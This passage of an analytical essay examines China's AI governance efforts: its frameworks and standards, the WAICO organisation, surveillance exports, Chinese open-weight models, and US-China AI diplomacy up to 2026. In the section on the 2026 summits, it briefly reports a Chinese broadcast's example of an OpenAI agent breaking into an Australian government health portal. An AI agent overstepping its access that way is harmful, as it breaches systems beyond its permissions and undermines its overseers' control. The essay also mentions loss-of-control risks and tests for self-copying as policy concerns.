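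Their main clauses fall into three groups, though a few would fit in more than one.

| Text | Political control | Development and access | Safety concerns that others share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Obey each country's laws; no interference in its "social systems and social order" | Open-source technology; no monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures"; a bigger say for developing countries | Human control; keeping AI from terrorists; testing by level of risk; privacy |
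| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Respect for sovereignty and "developmental differences" | Shared data, computing power, open-source platforms, training for poorer countries | Risk testing, emergency response, tracing misuse |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | "Information content risks" | Very little | Loss of human control; knowledge of weapons; flaws that spread from open-source models |
| UN position paper, 2026 | Digital sovereignty; governments in the lead | Free choice of AI products; open supply chains | No cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; global tests for the risks of large models |

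At least seven of the action plan's 13 points are about development and access, while one is about safety. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises a later Chinese plan for AI cooperation with a similar emphasis. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development. Clauses like these would help Chinese companies sell abroad and would put pressure on American export controls. They also appeal to poorer countries for reasons unrelated to the Party.

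Such clauses strengthen the Party only insofar as they make China richer. If that were enough, premise 1 would be true of almost anything Beijing might request, including lower tariffs, and would give no particular reason to worry about AI rules. The objection needs the narrower claim that Beijing wants rules that strengthen the Party's control over what people can say and know.

The safety clauses have become more specific, especially in Framework 2.0. It sorts risks into three classes, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider effects on society such as job losses. It also grades systems on five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely. Sheehan and Singer report new passages on nuclear, biological and chemical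 weapons, including a proposal to leave sensitive material on them out of training data. To prevent a loss of control, the drafters want humans to keep the final decision and suggest "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open-source models, they ask only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

An American official could support most of this. The Party has its own reason to fear runaway AI, since a system beyond human control is also beyond the Party's, but the two sides can share the goal without sharing the reason. For premise 1, it matters more which parts of the framework China enforces. Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. They also note how quickly Chinese frameworks become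 standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it was looking for organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. If that standard ends up requiring tests for weapons knowledge or self-copying, safety will have regained a place in Chinese regulation that it lost when the paragraph in TC260-003 disappeared.

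Political control is most visible in the UN position paper. The ministry wants to uphold "the leading role of the government" and objects to private companies' rules replacing the state's. A year earlier, its action plan devoted a point to "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, researchers and civil groups share the work with governments. The 2026 paper still invites those groups to participate, but with governments in charge.

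The paper also asks states to respect each other's digital sovereignty. Broadly, this means that each state alone decides how data, networks and AI are governed on its territory. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents it as the successor to cyber sovereignty, the older doctrine Beijing has long used to defend its control of the internet. But Ambassador Jia Guide defined the new term more narrowly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, saying it means countries can choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (*China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). On that definition, the principle is mainly an objection to American pressure on countries not to buy Chinese technology.

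### Two readings of one clause

The sovereignty clause in the 2023 initiative asks countries that provide AI products and services to other countries to "strictly abide by" the recipients' laws.

A liberal can read this as ordinary commercial law. The European Union already expects American and Chinese companies to follow its AI Act when they sell there, and Brazil or Kenya could use the same principle to make a Chinese chatbot company follow local privacy law. The initiative's next sentence opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation. Democratic governments make the same complaint about foreign propaganda, including Chinese propaganda.

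On an authoritarian reading, the laws that foreigners must strictly obey include Article 4 of the Interim Measures, so a company offering a chatbot in China would have to remove criticism of the Party, and any government that objected would be disrespecting Chinese sovereignty. The clause has no exception for laws that violate human rights. The sentence after it also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's "social order", which might cover a chatbot that gave people in a one-party state an honest account of their rulers. Within China, TC260-003 uses a similar phrase, listing undermining "social stability" as one of the eight socialist-values risks.

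The wording allows both readings, and Beijing's domestic record suggests that Chinese officials would use the second, authoritarian one. That reading would shield governments that censor, but it would not oblige others to start. A democracy could accept the clause and keep its own law on free speech, though it would then be in a weaker position to criticise China's.

### How far Chinese and American documents overlap

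The most systematic evidence that Beijing's concerns are widely shared comes from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read each document line by line in its original language and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method involved. They then graded the two countries' agreement on each topic as "strong" if most or all of the material matched, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

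| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

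There is real common ground here, particularly on the engineering, but the study is limited evidence on premise 1. Its list of eight risks omits political content, the subject that most worries critics of Beijing, so it could not measure disagreement there. The "strong" rating for transparency rests partly on TC260-003, which requires companies to explain to users how their services work and also to filter out subversion.

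The two countries can also use similar wording for different purposes. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both want to test models before release, but that Chinese tests focus more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities that threaten national security. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state think tank did include hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question is whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon than it already is with an internet search.

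The two sets of documents are not well matched either. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents but only three of the American ones. Much of the American material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public, so their findings bear on China's domestic thinking and offer little evidence about its diplomatic texts. Two of the researchers graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed.

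### Whether vague wording is harmless

The usual reply to premise 1 is that most of Beijing's proposals abroad are either too vague to matter or things many governments already want. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the United States in 2023, and co-sponsored the American resolution on AI at the UN in 2024. European politicians talk about digital sovereignty when they want to depend less on American technology. A Chinese expert told China Daily that Framework 2.0 brings the country closer to international norms on trustworthy AI.

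Developing countries have asked for similar language. In 2025 negotiations on the UN's digital agenda, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, proposed text on states' sovereign right to set national rules for the internet and govern "the digital sphere within their jurisdiction" (UN DESA). China usually negotiates alongside the bloc, which weakens the proposal as evidence of independent support. But the proposal also says states must comply with international law, a limit that the sovereignty clause in China's 2023 initiative lacks. International law includes the main human rights treaty on civil and political rights, which protects free expression and which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified.

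Critics can answer that vague terms get defined later, and that whoever takes part then decides what they mean. China's own rules are an example. In July 2023, the Interim Measures made upholding "core socialist values" a legal duty, when the phrase was still a slogan. Seven months later, the phrase covered eight categories of forbidden content, with a recommended minimum of 200 keywords for each. A phrase such as "social order" in an international text might become just as specific once a standards committee had to define it.

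The comparison has limits. In China, one party controls the regulator, the standards committee and the courts, so nobody could stop the slogan from becoming a filter. A UN phrase would have to get past delegations that disagree about its meaning, and many such phrases stay vague for decades. Beijing also built its censorship system without relying on any international text on AI. Such a text could let it argue that its censorship is a recognised form of AI safety. That argument might be useful against foreign critics and to other governments that want to copy the system.

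The Chinese word *anquan* makes that argument easier because it means both "safety" and "security". TC260 called its 2024 document "Basic security requirements" in English, while the American translators chose "safety" because the text is mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems. In Chinese, a joint statement on AI safety would therefore use a word that already covers harm to the image of the state in Chinese regulation. Yaqiu Wang's warning that the two sides mean different things by the term applies even when both negotiate in good faith.

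Wording would matter most in a common scale of AI risks. The ministry's position paper calls for global standards for assessing the risk levels of large models, and Framework 2.0 shows what a Chinese draft might look like. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the framework's drafters want to advance global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The framework's list of nearly thirty risks includes both nuclear weapons and politically unwelcome content. If American negotiators accepted the whole list, they would be agreeing that dissent is a safety risk. A scale limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could use the framework's five grades without giving the Party any new say over speech.

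## How China spreads its rules, and how far it has succeeded

Premise 2 is right that China is trying to spread its AI rules. Chinese delegations send standards bodies hundreds of proposals a year, and 38 states have signed up to WAICO, Beijing's new AI organisation. Chinese companies also supply networks, cameras and free models to much of the world. There is far less evidence that other governments have adopted Chinese AI rules, and almost none that they have copied the controls on political content, which are the subject of premise 1.

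Critics of Beijing often cite China's proposals, its funding, or the signatories to its initiatives as evidence that others have adopted its rules. Proposals and funding show effort, and signatures show membership. To show adoption, a critic needs a standard that an international body has published, or a rule that a government outside China has put into force. A government could join WAICO for its training courses and still model its AI law on the European Union's.

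### Standards bodies

ISO writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, through a committee called SC 42. Each country has one national body and one vote. China's is the Standardization Administration, a government agency, and America's is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. A proposal becomes a standard in roughly five steps:

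1. A national body proposes a new standard. The committee's participating members vote on whether to start work. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and usually at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. The country that made the proposal usually provides the project leader.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft until they reach a consensus.
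4. National bodies vote on the result. It passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against.
5. If the text has changed in substance since then, they vote again under the same thresholds before ISO and IEC publish it.

Developing a standard often takes about three years. If 30 participating members vote, at least 20 have to approve, however many proposals China has made that year. But making many proposals lets a country choose what the committee works on and puts its experts in charge of drafts, and smaller delegations may not have the staff to read everything.

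*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC in 2025, a figure it attributes to China's State Council Information Office. Chinese government bodies, companies and committees also tried to lead the development of 285 international standards, many more than the year before. Many of the proposals concerned AI and the internet, but the paper gives no separate figure for AI or for proposals that became standards. Both numbers therefore measure effort, and they come from a government with an interest in appearing active.

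Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether the numbers reflect real technical strength or a drive to maximise volume. Some Chinese local governments pay companies a bonus for leading an international standard, which gives companies a reason to file proposals even when they have little chance of being adopted. Chinese companies have also won real victories. In 2016, Huawei campaigned for the industry body that writes mobile phone standards to adopt a method called polar codes for correcting transmission errors in 5G. The body chose polar codes for control signals, but chose a rival method favoured by the American company Qualcomm for the much larger flow of user data. Huawei gained prestige and a stronger patent position, but the choice did not affect what people could say over a 5G network.

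The same is true of the best-known AI standards so far. SC 42's first chair worked for Huawei, while the American institute ran its secretariat. The committee's most prominent standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems and has no equivalent of TC260-003's list of forbidden political content.

Standards on surveillance are closer to the Party's interests. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were writing proposals on facial recognition and video monitoring for the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, which had already approved some of them. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they have few specialists to write their own. This is a limited form of adoption, because a technical standard for a camera system does not require a government to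 buy the system, and does not determine whom the government may watch.

China's most ambitious proposal at the ITU failed. In 2019, Huawei, two state-owned telephone companies and China's industry ministry proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, the common format that lets any network pass data to any other. They called it "New IP" and said that future uses such as holograms and remote surgery would need it. Critics feared that the design would help state-controlled operators identify users and cut them off. European governments objected, as did the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that maintains the existing protocol, which saw no need to replace it. The ITU never adopted New IP, but the proposal's backers later reintroduced parts of it under other names.

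Beijing can avoid such votes by working with its neighbours directly. Wong and Fedasiuk mention an announcement of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese standards as a reference for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In September 2025, China and ASEAN also agreed to pursue a joint "AI Plus" plan modelled on Beijing's strategy for getting businesses to use AI. The arrangement with Laos and Cambodia comes closest to other countries adopting a Chinese AI standard. But Wong and Fedasiuk do not describe what the joint standards contain, and a shared standard for voice recognition would support this objection much less than a shared list of forbidden topics would.

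### WAICO's members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no country had formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony on 16 July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Dominica signed two weeks later, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed the next day (National Business Daily, 2026).

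SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists these 37 states. It counts 16 in Asia, including Russia, and 13 in Africa. The other eight are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia in Europe. By mid-August there were 38 members, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which does not name the new one. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson gave the same total on 9 November (Yicai, 2026). Recruitment therefore appears to have stalled since August, unless the ministry's count of "founding members" excludes states that joined later.

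A centre linked to the Chinese government, cited by SESEC, estimates that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, they have closer to two fifths of the world's people, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

No EU member has joined, and the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea are not on the list of 37. India chose to stay out, although it is in BRICS with China, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. Several other states that Beijing might have hoped would join are also missing, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria and Singapore.

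Signing does not commit a state to China's view of AI. Members can also belong to American-led groupings, and Serbia, an EU candidate, would have to bring its law into line with the EU's AI Act before it could join the EU. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 still calls Serbia's signature a wake-up call. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, he argues that a European state has given early legitimacy to a body that Beijing built to make its own approach look normal.

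### What the WAICO agreement allows

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the most detailed legal reading of the agreement. Any state may apply to join, without meeting criteria for human rights or technical capacity. A Council of member states approves applications and makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. A member can leave on a year's notice.

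WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions under Article 3 include matching suppliers of AI with members that need it, training officials and supporting open-source development. The function most relevant to premise 2 is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes very similar wording from another body in which China is prominent, so diplomats seem to be reusing the phrase. A Russian-language regional telecoms group that includes six WAICO members lists "harmonizing technical standards" among WAICO's main functions (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)).

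None of the functions Magliveras lists for WAICO lets it make law for its members or punish them. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles one day, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore because its own AI process has no prospect of producing a treaty. Members would first have to agree to be bound, and none has yet done so.

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, a proposal needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. The smallest number of votes that could carry a decision, if everyone present voted, is therefore quite low:

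| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed at the smallest valid meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

(Magliveras gives 13 votes for 29 members, but two thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.) The rules give China one vote and no veto. If all 38 members attended a meeting, any 13 could block a decision. China would more likely get its way through its position as the host and the member with the most to offer the others.

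The funding rules could add to that influence. Members pay annual contributions based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which reserves its lowest class for the poorest countries. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. Alibaba or Huawei could therefore help fund it, though the Council would have to approve the gift, and the agreement prohibits contributions that distort WAICO's purposes.

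Most of this is not yet in place. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to the published decision. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify and that it was working to get the organisation running (Yicai). Two more ratifications would legally establish WAICO, but with only three members. The other 35 signatories would have no vote until they ratified too.

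### What members get, and whose laws they copy

The day after the signing, Xi opened the Shanghai conference by offering that, over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places on AI for developing countries, set up cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and help bring a Chinese weather warning system to 30 countries (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Even if all the training places went to WAICO's other members, each would get only about 27 a year, though that could still matter to a ministry with three people working on AI.

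Training foreign officials is another plausible way for China to spread its rules. An official who learns from the Cyberspace Administration how to regulate chatbots may go home and draft similar rules. Caster argues in CEIAS's collection that bodies like WAICO shape what counts as good practice by training officials and building networks among them. Members can then, Caster argues, promote China's approach in more powerful forums. But Caster describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

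Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules. She sees it as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries, and expects it to help Beijing mostly by broadening its partnerships, building support for its positions at the UN and creating openings for Chinese AI. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing, because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

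The AI laws of WAICO's signatories are a better test of China's influence than WAICO's speeches, and they do not suggest that China has become the usual model. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that grades systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Kazakhstan's law, signed in November 2025, takes a similar approach and bans certain uses. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in 2024. All three texts predate WAICO, so they cannot show what it will achieve, but three years of Chinese initiatives on AI governance had not stopped these countries from borrowing from the EU.

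### Infrastructure and surveillance technology

Wong and Fedasiuk consider combining rules with infrastructure the most important way China spreads its rules. Since 2017, Chinese state-owned and private companies have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion for digital projects in 106 countries, under a programme called the Digital Silk Road. The projects include telephone networks and "smart city" systems, which link cameras and other sensors to a control centre. The total averages roughly $23 million per country per year over about nine years.

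Two analysts describe how buying Chinese equipment could lead a country to adopt Chinese-style rules. A government buys cheap Chinese hardware, Chinese consultants advise the ministry drafting the regulations, and Huawei has already equipped the government's data centre. Chinese-style regulation is then the convenient choice, and it favours buying more from China. The account is plausible, especially for countries with few regulators of their own. But the analysts say only that countries "may be more likely" to adopt such regulations, and they do not name one that has done so for AI because of its infrastructure.

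Internet law offers better evidence. Freedom House, an American non-profit, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2018* that Chinese officials trained Vietnamese officials in 2017, and that Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law closely resembling China's the following year. Freedom House described similar sequences in Uganda and Tanzania. Three countries would be a small share of WAICO's 38 signatories, and Uganda is not a signatory, but Vietnam's law is adoption in the full sense. It is harder to say how much China caused it, because Vietnam is a one-party state whose rulers already wanted to control the internet. They might have written much the same law without the training, after reading China's online.

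The most careful research on exports concerns surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected records of AI export deals between 2008 and 2021. An early version covered about 1,600 deals with 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made the most deals involving facial recognition, with 201, followed by American companies with 128.

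The economists then asked whether Chinese surveillance AI went to different kinds of government from other advanced technology. They compared it with American AI exports and with China's exports in other advanced fields, and found three patterns:

- China specialises in surveillance AI more than it does in other advanced technologies.
- Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to buy this technology from China. The economists found no such tilt in American AI exports, or in China's other advanced exports.
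- Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it in years of domestic unrest, and their institutions tend to deteriorate around the same time.

The comparisons make some innocent explanations less likely. If autocracies simply bought everything from China, the same tilt should have appeared in its other exports. But the study cannot show that the cameras caused institutions to decline, because a government facing protests may respond by both buying cameras and jailing journalists. Counting deals also gives a small pilot the same weight as a national network and does not show how the police used either.

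The study is also about trade in a product, not the spread of rules. A government can buy Chinese cameras without changing its privacy laws, or pass harsh surveillance laws and buy American cameras. The economists do show that Chinese companies supply tools of political control to governments that want them. This trade is arguably a more immediate danger to dissidents than anything in a UN resolution.

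### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the only channel through which the Party's content rules clearly reach people abroad. The filtering that TC260-003 requires still affects a model after it leaves China. Wong and Fedasiuk cite DeepSeek's models, which refuse to discuss the massacre of 4 June 1989 and repeat official positions on Taiwan. Much of this behaviour persists when someone downloads a model and removes its basic filters, so a student in Nairobi may get a censored answer even though no Kenyan law requires it.

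These models have spread widely because they are good and cheap. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's campaign to lead AI governance would make little progress without them. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the WAICO signing, and by August the model ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Anthropic models.

Estimates of use vary widely. Chatham House, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts total downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at nearly one billion. ChinaTechNews.com, citing Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reports more than three billion in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. The two Qwen figures must measure different things. Neither shows how many people use the models, since one company's automated systems may download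 the same model thousands of times. Still, Qwen is well ahead of its American open-weight rivals on Hugging Face's numbers.

A government can use a Chinese model without adopting China's rules. A ministry that runs its help desk on Qwen does not have to draw up a keyword list, and it can switch to another model next year. Users can also retrain open weights. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Most users will not retrain a model, particularly if they only want help with code or translation. Blablová suggests in CEIAS's collection that the models might gradually lead countries to adopt China's governance principles, but no one has yet documented a case.

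Commercial pressure might weaken the channel. A Chinese company can legally offer foreigners a less filtered model and has growing reason to do so, although maintaining two versions costs more. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that text models earn little in China and that Chinese laboratories get an increasing share of their revenue from abroad. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, warns in CEIAS's collection that open weights leave developers almost unable to charge for their models, which could leave them without enough money to build the next generation.

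Beijing may also restrict foreign access to Chinese AI models. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights (Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*). If officials ended these downloads, they would be putting control of the technology ahead of influence abroad.

### What Chinese-style rules would cost American companies

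If other countries did adopt China's rules, American companies would lose business. Suppose a government in South-East Asia required AI developers to audit their training data as TC260-003 does, register their algorithms before launch, and label AI content to a Chinese standard. Chinese models would comply from the start. Wong and Fedasiuk see three options for an American developer, all of them bad:

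1. It could build a separate version for that country, filter the training data and outputs, and pay for continuing reviews.
2. It could stay out and leave the market to Chinese competitors.
3. It could accept the rules for its existing service, suppress answers that the government disliked, and take the criticism at home.

The cost of making a separate version is largely fixed, so it matters most in small markets. If a company expected to earn $5 million a year in profit from a country before compliance costs, and compliance cost $20 million a year, it would leave. It might stay if ten such countries shared one set of rules, because the same version could serve them all. Chinese developers have an advantage because their home market is large enough for sales there to cover the cost of compliance before they export anything.

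Google launched a censored search engine in China in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. In 2018, its employees protested a plan to return. Wong and Fedasiuk expect generative AI to be harder to censor than search, because a company can remove links from search results more easily than it can predict everything a chatbot might say.

They probably understate how many choices developers have. Developers can put a filter between the model and its users, which is much cheaper than retraining but catches less. They can also let a local partner take responsibility, as Apple did by using Alibaba to provide AI features for iPhones in China. Some American companies are also willing to censor. Microsoft has run a censored version of its Bing search engine in mainland China for years.

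The evidence that rules can drive companies away comes mostly from Europe. Wong and Fedasiuk note that Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, blaming a European competition law, and that Meta also held back some of its models. These cases show that compliance costs are real, and that governments can impose them without copying Beijing. A country that modeled its AI law on the EU's could also deter American developers.

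How much the Party would gain depends on which Chinese rules a country copied. A labelling standard could bring Chinese companies more sales without restricting speech. A requirement to filter training data for threats to "social stability" would first protect that country's government from its own critics. It would protect Beijing only if that government chose to filter out criticism of China too.

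## Whether cooperating with Washington adds to Beijing's influence

So far, cooperation with Washington has given Beijing some extra prestige but very little extra power to write AI rules. Premise 3, on which the objection most depends, is therefore weak when applied to the dialogue and alert channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026. The premise would be much stronger for joint standards, which they have not agreed to write.

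### Who would see Beijing as a rightful author

Legitimation occurs when a government gains standing as a rightful maker of rules because others treat it as one. Standing is different from power. North Korea has the power to wreck a nuclear weapons agreement, but few governments would ask it to help draft one. China already has far more standing than North Korea, with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and some of the world's best AI models, so critics of cooperation need to show that American recognition adds to it.

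Third countries are the most important audience for AI rules, because their ministries decide whose law to copy and which organisations to join. If a summit with the American president raised Beijing's standing among them, more might have joined WAICO after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, but its reported membership did not grow between August and early November. This is a rough test, since governments can take a year to make such decisions. The first 29 members signed in July, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, which a critic could cite as evidence that cooperation helped Beijing recruit them. But Li Qiang had proposed the organisation long before that agreement, and its members can use Chinese training and technology whether or not Washington approves.

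Beijing might even lose some support in developing countries by working closely with Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg thinks the warning was about American chip controls, or about regulations that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. If China and the United States agreed on which models were too dangerous to release, Pakistan could make the same complaint about both.

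Chinese citizens also heard a flattering account of the September summit. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (央视新闻, 2026), a programme released in October by the state broadcaster's news service, presented China and the United States as the two AI powers whose dialogue and rivalry would decide humanity's fate. Its examples of dangerous AI were American, including a US military system that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo and an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal. Coverage like this may make the Party look like America's equal, and the more careful of the two. But the Party can impose AI rules at home without convincing anyone that it has the right to, so any gain would be in its general popularity.

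The critics of the Sanders panel were worried about American lawmakers and voters. For legitimation to affect American law, members of Congress would have to support a rule partly because Beijing did. Trump has come closer to this than any other politician, but he cited China's position to oppose new rules. On the morning of the September talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares this post with the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

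### Four ways cooperation could help

Even if talks raise Beijing's standing, critics still have to explain how that standing would give it more influence over AI rules. They could point to four mechanisms, each of which needs different evidence.

One way cooperation could add to Beijing's influence is by giving China standing as a co-author. A Chinese diplomat in Jakarta or Nairobi could show officials a text with the American president's name on it, as proof that even Washington accepts China as an author of AI rules. This would lead to a rule only if the officials care what Washington thinks, do not already accept China in that role, and go on to adopt something Chinese. Many governments in Africa and South-East Asia already buy Chinese networks and take Chinese training, so their officials will often have accepted China in that role already.

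Either government can shape the agenda before anyone drafts a text, because it can keep a subject out of bilateral talks by refusing to discuss it. Beijing could insist that the talks cover only weapons and AI systems that escape human control, which would prevent American officials from raising censorship or exports of surveillance technology. It could also ask to add economic development to the agenda, then use the safety talks to ask for chips.

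Beijing could also get its own wording into joint texts, as it did in November 2009. In a joint statement during Barack Obama's first visit to China, the two governments agreed that respecting each other's "core interests" was extremely important. Beijing counts Taiwan and Tibet among its core interests, so the phrase could be read as an American promise not to interfere there. The Obama administration kept it out of the next joint statement, in January 2011. The mistake was embarrassing but reversible, partly because the phrase was in a political statement. A definition in a technical standard would have been harder to remove once companies had built products around it.

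Finally, Beijing could trade safety promises for concessions, as de la Bruyère and Picarsic predicted. It might promise to test its models for dangerous abilities if Washington let Chinese companies buy better chips. This would affect AI rules only indirectly, by helping Chinese companies build models that more countries want to use. But the worry is realistic, because the Chinese delegation protested about American restrictions on China's AI industry at the Geneva talks in May 2024, according to Beijing's account.

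### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The two governments came closest to writing general AI rules together in 2024, when each co-sponsored the other's resolution in the UN General Assembly.

The American resolution came first, on 21 March. Its title was *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. In it, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, and affirms that people have the same rights online as offline. It also encourages governments to have systems tested before release, protect privacy, support ways of identifying AI-generated content, and help developing countries get access to the technology.

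China's resolution followed on 1 July, with more than 140 co-sponsors. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* is mostly about helping poorer countries develop and use AI through training, infrastructure and shared knowledge. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote.

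Co-sponsorship gave each government some standing as a partner on the other's resolution. American support also allowed Beijing's resolution to pass unanimously, but it would have passed anyway. It had 140 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's 193 members, and most General Assembly resolutions need only a simple majority of those voting.

The United States did at least as well as China on wording. The Chinese resolution refers to the American one and reuses its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". China also endorsed a passage on human rights that is stronger than anything in its own *Global AI Governance Initiative* from the year before. Endorsing it had no visible effect on Chinese regulation. The 2025 national standard kept the filters for political content, and Chinese officials would probably reply to anyone quoting the UN passage that China already complies.

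Beijing gained more from the agenda. Its resolution made help for poorer countries a distinct UN topic with China as the lead sponsor, and that December China and Zambia set up a group of UN members to promote it. WAICO offers much the same help. The group is the best evidence for premise 3, because China used a UN text to start something it could then lead. But China could have done the same after winning an ordinary vote, and nothing the group promotes requires a member to filter speech.

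The joint text's phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment gave Beijing a debating point against Washington, but no concession. After the adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI did not help to create such an environment, and asked the United States to reverse them. The Biden administration did not, and in December it tightened its chip controls again.

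### What each side published after the 2026 summits

The summits of September and November 2026 are a harder test, because the leaders themselves took part and AI was high on the agenda. After such meetings, each government publishes a readout, its own summary of what the leaders said and agreed. Comparing the two readouts shows whose wording each side was willing to use.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
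|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The label "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Absent in September; in November, only in remarks attributed to Trump |
| Human control | Absent from the September passage on the dialogue; Bessent later spoke of "human judgment" | Xi called for it in both months |
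| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: both leaders agreed in November that humans must be involved | Absent from the November readout |

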